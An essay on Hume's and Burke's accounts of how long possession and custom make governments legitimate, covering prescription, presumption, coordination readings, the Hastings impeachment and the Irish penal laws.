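On Hume's view, custom can support almost any form of government. In his contribution to Liberty Matters' *Politics, Method, and Pluralism* (2018), the political theorist Andrew Sabl quotes a 1764 letter in which Hume treats French absolutism and the direct democracy practised in parts of Switzerland as "equally legal", provided that each has custom and authority behind it. Sabl thinks this position was reasonable then but no longer is, because later experience has shown that diverse modern societies need elected assemblies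 to settle their conflicts. His criticism is Humean, since it appeals to experience of human interests and still gives custom a role.

### How later kings make their ancestors lawful

Time can also change the standing of dead rulers. Hugh Capet took the French throne in 987, and his descendants still held it in Hume's day. Oliver Cromwell ruled Britain as Lord Protector from 1653, but his son lost power within a year of succeeding him. Hume observes that "the present king of France makes Hugh Capet a more lawful prince than Cromwell". Similarly, people regard Julius Caesar as the first Roman emperor because one-man rule lasted after him, but they call Sulla and Marius tyrants, although their titles were the same as his.

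Hume's explanation is again psychological. Once people accept a ruler's descendants, the mind goes "back upon its footsteps" and gives the ancestor the same right, because it thinks of the family as one thing. Hume says that success can excuse rebels in the same way. The settled freedom of the Dutch, for example, makes their revolt against Philip II of Spain look better.

This is persuasive as an account of reputations, but an Englishman deciding in 1655 whether to obey Cromwell could not use it, because he could not know whether Cromwell's family would stay in power. He had to compare Cromwell's present possession with the much older title of the exiled Stuarts. If later events could make Cromwell's rule lawful in 1655, this man's duty would have depended on events after he had to act. Hume can avoid this strange result by saying that we now *call* Capet lawful, but that the duties of tenth-century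 Frenchmen depended on the titles that existed then.

The habit also encourages people to invent respectable foundings. The French had obeyed Capet's line for seven centuries when Louis XIV ruled that his illegitimate sons could inherit if the legitimate line failed. The legitimate princes protested that the nation had chosen Capet and his descendants, and had kept the right to choose again if the line ended. Hume tells this story in a note and sides with the princes' opponent, the Comte de Boulainvilliers, who replied that Capet had taken the crown as usurpers always do, and that the estates recognised him only once he had it.

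### Whether believing in a title makes it real

Hume writes of rulers that "time alone gives solidity to their right", and in the same sentence that time makes any authority "seem just and reasonable". The first phrase is about whether a government is legitimate and the second about whether people believe it is. Hume's readers disagree about which of these he is explaining.

The political theorist Russell Hardin reads Hume as holding that science can explain our moral views but nobody can justify them as true. On this reading, the five sources of title are a psychological account of which facts lead people to feel loyal to which rulers, and Hume does not answer whether people *ought* to feel loyal.

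Sagar thinks Hume offers more than this. In Hume's moral theory, there is no standpoint outside human sentiment from which God or a philosopher could overrule it. If people generally judge that a government has authority, it does, and they owe it obedience. Sagar applies this to absolute monarchy, which Locke said was not a form of civil government at all. Hume answers that the subjects of absolute monarchs think they owe obedience, and in his view they therefore do owe it.

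Sagar's reading seems circular. The subjects believe that their king has a right because his family has ruled for so long, yet on this reading he has the right because they believe it. A comparison with money may resolve the problem. A shopkeeper who believes that a banknote is worth ten pounds is correct, even though it has that value only because people generally accept it. In the same way, a subject could be right that the king has a title even if the title consists only of general acceptance.

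Hume's note to his claim that opinion on these matters is nearly infallible raises a more serious difficulty. He says the claim is strictly true only of qualities that depend on sentiment alone. He puts off the question of whether anyone's taste in morals can be wrong, saying that it hardly matters in the meantime because people's sentiments are so uniform. But they are not uniform when a country has split between York and Lancaster, or between Hanover and Stuart, so general opinion can't settle who has the better title in the disputes where people most need to know.

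Hume has a better argument that does not depend on opinion being infallible. In the section on the measures of allegiance, he says that "imitation and custom are not sufficient" to explain obedience, because something must have led people to obey before there was any custom to imitate. He thinks only the public interest could have done so. Together with the argument for general rules, this gives a two-step justification. We need some accepted way of settling who rules, and people will accept length of possession. A subject should therefore obey the long-established government, even if he could design a better one.

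This partly answers Simmons, who objected that the general good does not tie anyone to a particular government. Custom favours the Danish government in Denmark and the Swedish one in Sweden, though Simmons could still reply that this applies to tourists as much as to citizens. The argument also makes a title's value depend on the peace it secures, so a title loses its value when it stops securing peace. It leaves open which ways of producing loyalty are acceptable. Sagar admits in a note that Hume never dealt with this question, and refers the reader to a test proposed by Bernard Williams.

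### Rulers as conventions

Several modern readers develop the two-step argument using game theory. A convention, in their sense, is a practice that each person follows because others do, and it need not have been formally agreed. For example, English speakers call a cup a "cup" because other English speakers do. Hardin finds in Hume a powerful theory of convention as a main source of political order. Sabl, in *Hume's Politics* (2012), applies the idea to Hume's *History of England*, which he reads as a study of how conventions of authority arise, adapt to new conditions, decay and disappear.

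Suppose two families claim the crown. Every subject gets 2 units of benefit if the whole country backs the same family, and nothing if it splits and goes to war. Each person's best choice is to back whichever family the others will back, but the benefit is the same for either family, so it doesn't determine which one that will be. If one family has reigned for a hundred years, everyone knows it and knows that the others know it, so people can expect one another to back that family. Even a man who would get 3 units under the rival family should back the reigning one and get 2, as long as he expects everyone else to back it.

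Hume says that a nation's interest requires a fixed succession, but not any particular way of fixing it. He argues that so many countries would never have settled on the same rule if blood relationship did not already attract people's attention. In game-theoretic terms, the need for a fixed rule creates a coordination problem, and the imagination picks the solution. Sabl's chapter *Crown and Charter* (2012) examines how "examples and precedents" come to count as "uniform and ancient", which suggests that people partly decide what to treat as old.

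Brian Barry (2010), in *David Hume as a Social Theorist*, argues that Hardin uses the wrong game to explain Hume, who was mainly concerned with the prisoner's dilemma. In that game each person does better by breaking a rule whatever the others do, though all of them do worse if everyone breaks it. For example, someone who doesn't pay his share towards a navy is still safe from invasion if the rest pay, so he has a reason to cheat even when he knows exactly what they will do. Only very small societies can control this without a state. Barry finds the same argument in Hobbes. He also objects to Hardin's statement that Hume thought the whole apparatus of contracts silly, because in the *Treatise* the first governments begin when people assemble, choose magistrates and promise to obey them.

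Barry is probably right about why Hume thinks large societies need a government, since Hume keeps returning to people's temptation to break the rules for a present advantage. But this damages the coordination reading less than it seems to, as a country that needs a government because of the prisoner's dilemma can still face a coordination problem in deciding which family will run it.

Coordination does not explain some of Hume's own observations, however. People can coordinate very quickly, as Sweden did when it moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right in a single morning in 1967. If subjects only wanted to do what everyone else was doing, a usurper who was firmly in control would have all the title he needed within a month rather than a century. Coordination also does not explain why the Jacobites risked their lives for a family that most of the country had abandoned.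 Hume thinks people feel something stronger than a wish to do as their neighbours do. The need to coordinate explains why their attachment to an old family is useful, but the attachment itself comes from habit and imagination, and it can outlast its usefulness.

### When the duty to obey ends

For Hume, no length of possession protects a tyrant. He bases obedience on the security that people get from government, and concludes that when oppression becomes intolerable, "the cause ceases; the effect must cease also". The obligation he calls natural is our interest in obeying, and it ends as soon as the benefit does. But the moral obligation, our sense that disobedience is wrong, could continue from habit, because people are "mightily addicted to general rules" and apply them beyond the cases they were made for.

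Hume replies that people make an exception to a general rule when the exception is common enough to become a rule, and that tyranny is common enough. Everyone knows that rulers have the same passions as other men. Power gives them a closer interest in keeping order among their subjects, but it does not improve their character. People have therefore always allowed for resistance, and no reader of history blames those who fought Nero or Philip II.

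Hume thinks the duty to obey lapses only when the public interest in obedience fails "in any great degree, and in a considerable number of instances", so ordinary misgovernment does not end it. In *Of Passive Obedience*, published alongside his essay on the original contract, he calls resistance "the last refuge in desperate cases". He points to the harm of civil war and argues that a rebellious people also makes its rulers worse, because frightened rulers resort to violence they would otherwise have avoided. He thinks the ancients' praise for killing tyrants only made the surviving tyrants fiercer. He would also rather people not spend much time listing exceptions to the duty, because they are already too ready to find them.

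Hume compares the duty to obey with the duty to respect property. Property rules exist for the good of society and give way when keeping them would ruin it, so the governor of a besieged town will burn the suburbs if they shelter the enemy. The *Treatise* says more broadly that government is an invention for "mutual advantage and security" and binds nobody once it stops tending to provide them. This leaves open whose advantage counts. *Hume and Vanderschraaf*, a critical discussion of justice as convention, cites the philosopher David Gauthier's admission that a morality based on mutual advantage leaves out those who cannot contribute, such as people with severe disabilities from birth. A government could keep the peace to the benefit of nearly everyone while crushing a small minority that has little to offer and no power to cause trouble. Hume's exception for public ruin does not clearly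 cover that case.

Hume says subjects may resist in more cases under a mixed constitution, where the king shares power with a parliament. They may resist a king who tries to take over the other parts of the constitution, even if he has done nothing cruel. A right without a remedy would be absurd, so each part must be able to defend its own share of power. The English king could not personally be tried or punished, which left force as the only remedy against him. Hume describes Charles I and James II as harmless or even good men in private, but says they had to be opposed because they misunderstood the constitution and tried to make all the law themselves.

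After James forfeited the throne, Parliament also passed over his infant son. Hume thinks the boy, who had done nothing wrong, should strictly have had the same claim as if his father had died. If James had died innocent, Parliament would have appointed a regent. But the imagination, which gives a founder's son his title, can also take away the title of a king's son, because people who have approved one breach of the rules readily accept the next. Hardly anyone who supported removing James felt bound to his son.

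Combined with the French example, the rule about mixed constitutions has an uncomfortable result. While a parliament still has its share of power, its supporters may fight a king who tries to take it. If they fail, and a couple of reigns go by, custom gives the king a right to what he took. His subjects must then put up with everything short of grievous tyranny, because they no longer have a mixed constitution to defend. Parliament's supporters must therefore resist early, when the situation is least likely to look desperate enough to justify resistance.

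### Hated rulers and the opinion of the guards

A ruler gains no title from time if his subjects go on hating him. Hume says that people usually obey a new government from fear and necessity, and that time gradually accustoms them to regard its rulers as lawful. If their feelings do not change, a ruler has no better title after twelve years than he had in his first month. He may still have present possession, which can be enough for a title if the old royal line has died out.

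It may seem surprising that such a ruler could last at all. The essay on first principles in Hume's *Essays, Moral, Political, and Literary* contains his best-known maxim about power, that "force is always on the side of the governed" and so rulers have only opinion to support them. A ruler can use other people's strength only if they are willing to lend it. Hume divides the opinions that make them willing into three kinds:

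- **Opinion of interest** is the belief that government in general is beneficial, and that the present one is as good as any other that could easily replace it.

- **Opinion of right to power** is the belief that these particular people are entitled to rule. Antiquity always produces it, Hume says, and people will spend blood and treasure for it.

- **Opinion of right to property** is the belief that people are entitled to what they own. James Harrington, a seventeenth-century republican, had made property the foundation of all government. Hume thinks this goes too far, because a government can last for ages while the rich have no share in it. But if the constitution gives them even a small share, they can gradually enlarge it, as the House of Commons did.

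Fear, affection and the hope of personal reward also keep people obedient, but Hume considers them secondary because they strengthen an authority that must first exist for some other reason. A courtier, for example, hopes for a pension only because he already expects the king to have pensions to give.

Long possession matters to rulers for this reason, whether or not it gives them a right. A dynasty whose subjects believe in its title needs fewer soldiers and can survive a bad harvest or a foolish king. But Hume's maxim is about what keeps governments standing, and a government can stand without its people's approval. He says that opinion of interest makes a government secure when it prevails among most of the people "or among those who have the force in their hands". The sultan of Egypt could drive his unarmed subjects like animals against their will, as long as he led his mamluks, the soldiers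 who guarded him, "like men, by their opinion". So the maxim guarantees only that a despot has persuaded his guards. Even that assumes that force has to come from people who could refuse to supply it, an assumption that AI may weaken.

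## Burke's doctrine of prescription

Burke wrote in his *Speech on the Reform of the Representation of the Commons in Parliament* that all government stands on opinion, so anyone who takes away people's reverence for a government can bring it down. This is close to Hume's view. But Burke also claimed that an old government has a title to rule, like a landowner's title to land, and that its age is evidence of its quality.

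William Pitt the Younger had moved on 7 May 1782 for a committee to examine how the country chose its House of Commons. The distribution of seats had hardly changed for centuries. Some large new towns elected nobody, while decayed boroughs with few inhabitants elected two members each, and rich men openly bought and sold seats. Burke wanted to abolish many of the paid court posts that the Crown used to buy members' votes, but he opposed any change in who elected them. He probably never gave the speech, because his friends wanted Pitt's support for one of Burke's own bills. His executors found the unfinished draft and printed it under the date of Pitt's motion. Burke must have written part of it later, since he mentions public anger over a tax on receipts, which Parliament introduced in 1783.

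### The title of the House of Commons

Burke thought that most reformers claimed a natural right. Every man, they said, ought to govern himself, or send a representative where he could not go in person, and any other government was usurpation. Burke replied that in that case they were asking for far too little. People with a right to the whole government should not settle for one part of the legislature and leave the king, the lords, the judges and the generals unelected. A reformer who was content to leave these alone needed some reason for doing so, and Burke thought only one was available: Britain had a constitution "whose sole authority is, that it has existed time out of mind". His argument runs roughly as follows:

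1. Long, undisputed possession gives a good title to property, even if nobody can show that it began rightfully.
2. It gives a good title to political power too.
3. The king, the lords, the judges and the juries hold their powers by long possession and have no other title.
4. The House of Commons has held its powers in the same way for at least five hundred years.
5. So the Commons has as good a title as the rest, and a claim of natural right cannot displace it.

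Burke's evidence for the third premise is that people were still far from agreeing on when each of these institutions began. If the institutions' authority depended on their origins, nobody could yet know whether they had any authority. This is a good argument against a reformer who wanted to keep the king and the House of Lords, but it has no force against a republican such as Thomas Paine, who would happily conclude that they should be abolished too.

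The second premise extends prescription from land to government. Burke offers little support for it except that the title to property and the title to govern support each other, because government exists to protect property. A landowner whose family got its estate through a forgotten seizure would be unwise to argue that a bad beginning ruins a title. But this shows only that he should be consistent, and he could still point out that no court settles a government's title, as courts do for land.

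Prescription also requires a rival claimant whose time to claim has run out. The editor's notes to Burke's speech give the example of a man who can prove that his great-great-grandfather lost an estate by fraud, but is too late to recover it. According to the notes, Burke held that a long-established constitution was likewise immune to claims based on every man's original right to govern himself. The comparison is imperfect because the defrauded family had several generations in which to sue, while someone who came of age last year has missed no deadline. If the right to govern himself is his own, his ancestors could not have lost it for him.

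Burke later gave a different answer in a pamphlet of 1791, according to Bourke (1999) in *Sovereignty, opinion and revolution in Edmund Burke*. He argued that a "people" is a corporation and, like any corporation, artificial. Before a state exists there is only a crowd of individuals, who have no collective rights and therefore no sovereignty for a king to take. If this is correct, the people never had a claim, and Burke hardly needs prescription to defeat it. But the argument deals only with rights that people are supposed to hold as a body, and the reformers in the speech claimed a right for each man separately.

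### Age as evidence

Having called age the constitution's "sole authority", Burke adds "another ground of authority" only a few sentences later. This is presumption, and it does a different job. Prescription concerns who has the right to govern, while presumption concerns whether the arrangement is worth keeping. A man can have a perfect title to a house that is falling down. The argument from presumption can be put like this:

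1. The nation has long existed and flourished under its present constitution.
2. Nobody has tried the proposed replacement.
3. A constitution under which a nation has long flourished probably suits it, even if nobody can fully explain why.
4. So the nation should keep its constitution unless someone shows that it is a bad one.

Burke offers several reasons for the third premise, some better than others. He says a nation is "an idea of continuity", which extends through time as well as over a territory. Only the people alive that year can vote in an election, and they often vote when they are angry. A constitution that has lasted for centuries is a "deliberate election of ages and of generations", and therefore better evidence of what the nation wants.

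Hume's objection to tacit consent applies here too, since most English people in those five hundred years had no vote and no means of changing the constitution. Burke also creates a difficulty for himself in the *Reflections*, where he describes society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. If the unborn are members too, the dead do not speak for the whole nation any more than the living do, and the unborn may have an interest in reform.

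Burke soon stops relying on choice. He says the constitution comes from something "ten thousand times better than choice", namely the circumstances, tempers and habits of a people, which show themselves only over a long time. He compares it to a garment that adjusts itself to the body. Nobody needs to have chosen anything for this to happen. When a rule causes trouble, people complain, and judges or ministers bend it until the complaints die down. Others copy the adjustments that work. After some centuries the institution may fit the people better than any design could, although no one who worked on it understood the whole.

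Burke therefore refuses to measure the constitution against a theory of what the Commons is for. He argues that no legislator designed it according to a theory. Learned men studied how it worked, built theories from what they found, and then accused it of failing to match them. He says he objects only to bad theory, not theory as such, and that people can detect bad theory by comparing it with practice.

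Burke reasons the same way when he says that the individual is foolish, and so is the multitude when it acts without deliberation, but "the species is wise" and almost always acts right if it has time. Foolish people can produce a sensible institution if each generation notices some of the last one's mistakes and can correct them. This claim is much less plausible where those who suffer from a mistake have no power to correct it. Slavery, for example, existed in much of the world for thousands of years, and Burke himself drafted a code to regulate the slave trade and prepare for its end.

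### Fitness, force and luck

How strongly a constitution's age suggests that it is good depends on how likely a bad one would have been to last as long. Suppose that a good constitution has a 95 per cent chance of surviving any one crisis, and a bad one has an 80 per cent chance. After twenty crises, about 36 per cent of the good ones would remain, but about 1 per cent of the bad ones. If the two kinds were equally common at the start, a survivor would be about thirty times more likely to be good than bad. This is a strong presumption in its favour, and Burke would be right to demand a very good case from anyone who wanted to replace it.

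Now suppose that bad governments keep large and loyal armies, which raise their chance of surviving each crisis to 95 per cent as well. Then 36 per cent of both kinds survive, and survival is no evidence that a government is good. The same is true if outside circumstances determine which governments survive. Much of western Europe had assemblies of nobles, clergy and townsmen in the Middle Ages, and by Burke's time kings had abolished or stopped summoning many of them. The English Parliament may have lasted because it was better than the others, or because the Channel protected the country from invasion, so that English kings could not easily justify the standing armies that other kings used to intimidate their subjects.

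Burke partly guards against this by requiring that the nation has *flourished* as well as existed, and he credits the constitution with five hundred years of growing liberty and prosperity. This argument would not support a dynasty that held down a starving country for three centuries. But a country can flourish for reasons unconnected with its constitution, such as good harbours or plentiful coal, so the presumption still needs some evidence that the constitution contributed.

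He supplies some when he turns to the charge that the constitution is simply bad. He admits that saying it has always been like this answers only people who think it has degenerated. To those who say it is a bad one, he replies, "I answer, look to its effects." If unequal representation did harm, he argues, places with many members should be doing better than places with few. Cornwall sent 44 members to the Commons and Birmingham sent none. Yet Burke says that the over-represented counties had no better roads, canals, prisons or police than Yorkshire or Staffordshire, and that Warwick, which had its own members, was no richer or freer than Birmingham. He even suggests that members for tiny boroughs were useful, because they had fewer local interests to serve and could attend to the country as a whole.

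The test is sensible, but it can detect only one kind of harm. Burke says that inequality matters "between places and between classes", but he compares only places. Comparing Birmingham with Cornwall would show whether Parliament had neglected one in favour of the other. It would not show the harm done if a Parliament full of landowners passed laws that favoured landowners everywhere, because labourers in both places would be worse off.

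Burke is also less willing to hear evidence than his appeal to effects implies. He complains that the reformers are exposing the constitution's faults, and that Parliament has never before sat in judgment on it. He argues that attacks on ministers do little lasting damage, but that a people taught to despise its constitution loses its patriotism. He may be right about the danger. But a presumption is supposed to hold only until someone rebuts it, and nobody can rebut this one without listing the constitution's faults in public.

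### How old violence becomes lawful

In the speech, Burke avoids asking whether the British constitution began in a crime. The French Revolution forced him to be more explicit. In November 1789 the minister Richard Price preached a sermon in London praising the Revolution and claiming that the English had a right to choose their own governors. In *Reflections on the Revolution in France*, Burke answered that on this principle nearly every earlier English king had been a usurper, and all their laws were in doubt. He did not try to show that those kings had come to power innocently. Later in the book he says that prescription "mellows into legality" governments that began in violence.

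Burke makes this remark while explaining what the French revolutionaries might have had in their favour. If they had set up their government because they needed to replace a tyranny they had expelled, he says, mankind would have treated it as lawful at once, without waiting for prescription. So he thinks a government without a title normally gains one through long usage, but real necessity can make the wait unnecessary. He denies that the revolutionaries faced any such necessity.

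The French National Assembly had also taken over the land of the Church. Lucas points out that Burke relied on prescription to defend the Church's ownership, and never argued, as canon lawyers did, that nobody can ever take sacred property away. This was a strange defence of the French clergy, since it suggested that their right came from having kept the land rather than from having received it properly. Earlier in 1790 Burke had written to an Irish correspondent, Captain Thomas Mercer, who seems to have objected that the Church got its wealth in ages of superstition. Burke replied that many estates in Mercer's own neighbourhood had probably begun in armed seizure, but that this was "old violence", which time had made lawful.

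Burke's most emphatic statement of the doctrine also concerns Irish land. Irish Protestants held estates that English governments had confiscated from Catholics in the seventeenth century, and some of them said that Catholics must never vote, because a Catholic parliament would take the land back. In *The Works of the Right Honourable Edmund Burke, Vol. VI*, Burke tells his son Richard that these landowners slander their own titles by boasting of conquest and confiscation. They present themselves as robbers to have an excuse for oppressing the people they claim to have robbed. He says they should rest their ownership on "the solid rock of prescription" and stop worrying. Burke thus used the doctrine both to protect the landowners' estates and to take away their reason for denying Catholics the vote.

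The letter contains an argument that the speech lacks. A Catholic who wanted an estate back would have to prove that his ancestors once possessed it, so his claim would also rest on long possession, and the present owner's possession is more recent. "The last prescription eats up all the former", Burke concludes. He is right that the dispossessed family cannot both reject prescription and rely on it, but he does not explain why the later possession should take priority. If long possession gave the Catholic family a real title, whoever took the land wronged them, and a defender of the present owner has to say why that wrong no longer counts. Burke's best reason appears elsewhere in the letter, where he says that statesmen should not reopen old quarrels and punish innocent people for what their ancestors did. That reason concerns peace and the expectations of the living, and it does not depend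 on prescription being a law of nature.

The principle that "the last prescription eats up all the former" also means that no constitution is safe for ever, because a new government that replaces it and lasts acquires the title to rule. Thomas Christie, one of Burke's critics in 1791, complained that Burke had put the nation's most sacred rights on a very weak foundation, since "what time gives, time may take away".

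Burke never says how long a government must last to become legitimate. In the letter he calls prescription "not fixed in its term", though its principle belongs to the law of nature. This causes little trouble for land, because a statute can set the period. Parliament set one against the Crown in 1769, after the Treasury leased to Sir James Lowther some northern land that the Duke of Portland's family had held for about seventy years. The Act protected anyone who had possessed land for sixty years. For governments, Burke's examples vary widely. He credits the House of Commons with five hundred years, but Lucas notes that by 1794 Burke was granting the public a "prescriptive right" to read reports of Commons debates, which newspapers had printed openly for little more than twenty years. In 1796 a pamphleteer asked Burke when the usurpation that creates a government ends and the possession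 that makes it lawful begins.

### Where Burke got the doctrine

Historians disagree about whether Burke took this doctrine from English lawyers or from the older natural law tradition, or largely made it up. The answer affects what conditions he could reasonably have attached to it.

J. G. A. Pocock traced Burke's doctrine to seventeenth-century common lawyers such as Edward Coke and Matthew Hale. They held that English law was custom too old for anyone to remember its beginning. They argued that a custom that had satisfied people for so long must contain more wisdom than any one man's reason, even if nobody could give the reason for each rule. This argument is very close to Burke's presumption, but the lawyers' view of history fits less well with his own. Bourke points out that Burke, in an early work on English history, had criticised lawyers, and Hale above all, for believing that the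 law had changed little since antiquity. Burke knew that the constitution had changed a great deal, so Bourke regards "time out of mind" as deliberate rhetoric.

The lawyers also distinguished custom from prescription. Burke did not, and Lucas finds the same confusion in Samuel Johnson's dictionary. Custom was a rule for everyone in a place, whereas prescription gave a right to a particular person or body. The distinction matters because judges would not enforce a custom they thought unreasonable, and had a maxim that bad customs should be abolished. If the British constitution was a custom, the reformers were entitled to argue that it was a bad one. By calling it a title, Burke made their proposals look like an attempt to take someone's property.

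Francis Canavan and Peter Stanlis placed Burke in the tradition of natural law, which holds that human reason can discover moral rules that no government made. Many scholars had thought Burke cared only about experience and useful results. In *Edmund Burke's Conception of the Role of Reason in Politics*, Canavan (1959) calls this view "not wholly false but seriously defective". According to the Kirk Center's *Edmund Burke*, a review of one of Stanlis's books, Burke believed in real natural rights but thought that abstract reasoning could not define them and that revolutions fought over them would destroy them. He considered prescription a safer guide. In *Burke on law*, Loughlin (2015) finds both history and natural law in Burke, and says that for him a government gets its authority from the ends it serves rather than from how it was set up.

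This reading explains why Burke told his son that prescription was "rooted in its principle in the law of Nature", but it has trouble explaining why he left out the requirement that the possessor act in good faith. Lucas lists natural lawyers from Aquinas to Pufendorf who imposed that requirement. In the *Reflections* Burke cites the French jurist Jean Domat as saying that prescription is part of the law of nature, but Lucas shows that Domat attached moral conditions to it that Burke does not mention.

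Lucas concludes that the doctrine was largely new. Burke dropped the old requirements of good faith and a lawful ground and treated the passage of time as sufficient, when English judges were only beginning to move that way with their fiction of a lost grant. Lucas thinks Burke wanted a principle that would secure the results of past conquests while forbidding new ones. If so, the principle only half succeeds, because a new conqueror has no title but can expect his descendants to have one if they keep power long enough.

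Lucas's own notes suggest that the break was not complete. In 1772, when Burke supported a bill to stop the Church of England from reviving forgotten claims to land, he accepted that prescription required good faith. He also treated prescription as something Parliament granted by statute, whereas by 1793 he was calling it the "master" of such law. So he seems to have known the traditional conditions and stopped mentioning them as his claims for prescription grew. Samuel Burgess took up the dispute again in *Studies in Burke and His Time* (2018), with an article on Burke, the common lawyers and natural law.

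Bourke starts from Burke's belief that a sovereign is legally absolute, and asks what keeps its power moderate in practice. The answer is opinion, which Burke thought had grown slowly in Europe out of habits of honour, deference and respect for property. Bourke traces the idea to Sir William Temple, who wrote in 1672 that the governed, who are many, always have the strength, while the few who govern have authority, which comes from opinion. Hume repeated this almost word for word. On Bourke's account, prescription gives a government its title, and presumption is the popular feeling that supports it.

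Burke places presumption "in the constitution of the human mind", which supports Bourke's reading. But Burke immediately describes it as a reason for preferring a tried system to an untried one, and a reason can be good even when few people accept it. He needed a reason that would hold even if few people accepted it, because he was writing against people who had lost their reverence for the constitution, and he thought they were mistaken.

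### Hume and Burke compared

Hume and Burke differ over what the passing years contribute to a government that began in force. In Hume they work on the subjects, who come to feel that the ruler has a right to their obedience. Burke thinks that they also give the government a title comparable to ownership, and allow the constitution to absorb the experience of the people who live under it. Four imaginary governments show the difference:

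| Government | Hume | Burke |
|---|---|---|
| Old, accepted and prosperous | Title by long possession | Title by prescription, and a strong presumption in its favour |
| Old and accepted, but poor and badly run, though not tyrannical | The same title | Title by prescription, but little presumption |
| Old and prosperous, but most subjects now deny its right | The title weakens along with the belief | Title and presumption both remain, though the government may fall |
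| Five years old, with no serious rival | Present possession may be enough | No title yet, unless necessity created it |

Hume could call French absolutism and Swiss democracy equally legal without admiring either, because he does not have to think that an old constitution is a good one. Burke also expects different nations to need different constitutions, but he thinks a constitution's age is some evidence that it suits its nation. His doctrine gives a subject more reason to be loyal than Hume's does, but it also makes a larger factual claim, which a history of misgovernment could refute.

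Hume and Burke also treat consent differently. Older lawyers thought that an owner who kept silent for long enough had agreed to his loss. Hume abandoned this view and held that possession creates the title first and the people's approval follows. Burke kept a version of the lawyers' view in his "election of ages and of generations", although he had just ridiculed the idea that government depends on each man's consent.

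A government that quickly removed its subjects' scruples could presumably acquire Hume's kind of title early. Burke's presumption would take longer to acquire. Even if a government persuaded everyone within a decade that its constitution was excellent, it would not yet have gone through the wars, bad harvests and incompetent ministers that might show otherwise.

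## Where Burke refused to let time count

In his speech on parliamentary reform, Burke treats long possession as enough to give a government its title. Yet he spent much of his career attacking practices that had gone on for decades or centuries. Lucas lists several people to whom Burke denied a right based on time, among them Warren Hastings, the governor of Bengal, and the Jacobins, the radicals who took over the French Revolution. Burke also denied that age could justify the penal laws against Irish Catholics. The reasons he gives vary from case to case.

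### Hastings and the custom of Asia

Hastings governed Bengal from 1772 to 1785 for the East India Company, a trading company that had come to rule a large part of India. The House of Commons impeached him for corruption and oppression, and Burke led the prosecution before the House of Lords. The trial began on 13 February 1788. By March 1794 the court had sat for 118 days, according to a report by Burke in *The Works of the Right Honourable Edmund Burke, Vol. XI*. The Lords acquitted Hastings the following year.

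Burke was willing to overlook how the Company had acquired its power in Bengal, and wanted the Lords to judge how Hastings had used it. The British had won Bengal by intrigue and war only about thirty years earlier, far too recently for prescription, but Burke did not argue that they had no right to rule it. He told the Lords that it was best to draw a veil over how any government began, and that a nation that had gained power by a revolution should then make it secure through good laws.

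Hastings's defence, as Burke described it, was that rulers in Asia had always held arbitrary power, meaning power bound by no law, and that he had governed as they did. Burke answered on moral and historical grounds in his opening speech, printed in *The Works of the Right Honourable Edmund Burke, Vol. 09*. His moral answer was that nobody can have arbitrary power. Conquest does not confer it, and people cannot create it by agreement, because they cannot sign away their own rights and duties. A ruler cannot inherit it either, since "no man can succeed to fraud, rapine, and violence".

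The remark about inheritance seems to contradict Burke's later claim that time makes "old violence" lawful, because prescription lets a conqueror's grandson keep what his grandfather seized. The two are consistent only if the grandson can inherit the throne without inheriting a right to plunder the people.

Burke admitted that every state has some supreme authority that no court can punish. Nobody could call the House of Lords to account for a corrupt judgment, for example. But he said that an act does not become right because nobody can punish it. In any case, Hastings was an official, not a sovereign, and he wanted the protection of law at his own trial after denying it to the people he governed.

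Burke's historical answer was that Hastings had described Asia wrongly. He said that Muslim rulers were bound by a law they believed God had given, and that the Ottoman sultan could not impose a tax and needed a legal ruling to take a subject's life or property or to declare war. Burke had also read the *Institutes* of the conqueror Tamerlane and found no claim to arbitrary power in them. He blamed Asia's many murders and robberies on usurpers who had broken their countries' laws.

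This account is too flattering to the sultans. Burke concedes that the law could depose a sultan only if no faction of soldiers protected him. At home, he complained that English reformers judged a working constitution by a theory, yet he judged the working governments of Asia by their law books. His best defence is that these books contained old laws to which subjects could appeal, whereas the reformers' theory was not part of English law.

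Hastings could also point out that other Company officials had taken presents from Indian rulers. In *The Works of the Right Honourable Edmund Burke, Vol. X*, Burke replies that their example was no excuse, because the Company had sent Hastings to stop the practice. In 1765 the Company had ordered its servants to sign agreements not to take presents, but they put off signing for eleven months while they collected more. Yet Burke did let time excuse newspapers that had broken the rules by printing parliamentary debates. The difference seems to be that the reports helped the public watch its rulers, while the presents came from money that officials had squeezed out of their subjects.

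Burke also did not accept that an old acquittal had settled anything. In 1760 a British major put his seal to a paper promising a reward for the capture or murder of the Mughal emperor's heir. Two years later the Company's council in Calcutta held an inquiry and cleared him. Hastings was one of the judges, although a witness had earlier sworn that Hastings was the interpreter when the major agreed to the plan. The witness now thought he had been mistaken, and Hastings could not remember. Burke told the Lords that the accomplices had tried one another. In property law, years without a successful challenge help the possessor because the owner could have gone to court, but the Company's subjects had no independent court to go to.

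In the same speech, Burke defended long possession when it belonged to the governed. He accused Hastings of confiscating nearly all the landed property in Bengal in peacetime and auctioning it corruptly, after which landholders could no longer regard themselves as owners. Hastings had thus ignored the oldest claims in the country, even though he appealed to its customs.

### A century of penal laws in Ireland

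Burke wrote his unfinished *Tracts on the Popery Laws* in about 1765, when many of the penal laws were more than fifty years old. Catholics made up at least two thirds of Ireland's population. They could not buy land or take a lease of more than 31 years, and if a lease broke the rules, the first Protestant to report it could claim the property. They could not enter the legal profession, and a Catholic who taught children, even in a private house, committed a felony.

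Burke argues that the penal laws against Irish Catholics were not true laws. A law needs the people's consent, and he presumes that they consent to whatever the legislature does for their benefit, even when they cannot see how it will help them. But nobody could suppose that shutting most of a nation out of the ordinary advantages of society was for its benefit, so consent could not be presumed. He adds that the laws would have been void even if every Irish Catholic had voted for them, because God's law stands above any community and forbids it to ruin itself.

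Hume attacked a different use of consent. He denied that a peasant consents to a government by staying in the country. Burke infers consent from the peasant's interest, so he need not claim that the peasant chose anything. But his argument then depends mostly on the benefit to the peasant, and he could have left out consent and said only that a law must serve the people it binds.

Burke names equity and general utility as the only two foundations of law. The utility must be that of the whole community, since a robber can also say that robbery is useful to him. Burke also puts great weight on numbers, and calls a law against the majority "a law against the people itself". But he objected to the persecution of minorities too, and condemned Louis XIV for withdrawing toleration in 1685 from the French Protestants, who were a small part of the nation. He argued that anyone who let one large group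 profit at the expense of the rest would have no reason to refuse a smaller group, and would end by letting a single man profit at the expense of everyone.

The age of a law still counts for something. Burke says that a legislator who makes a new law must avoid injustice even to one person, because he can drop the plan without upsetting anything. Repealing an old law is harder, since "laws, like houses, lean on one another", and a small unfairness may not justify the disturbance. Age therefore raises the amount of harm that a critic has to show, but a law that does serious and widespread wrong is void however old it is.

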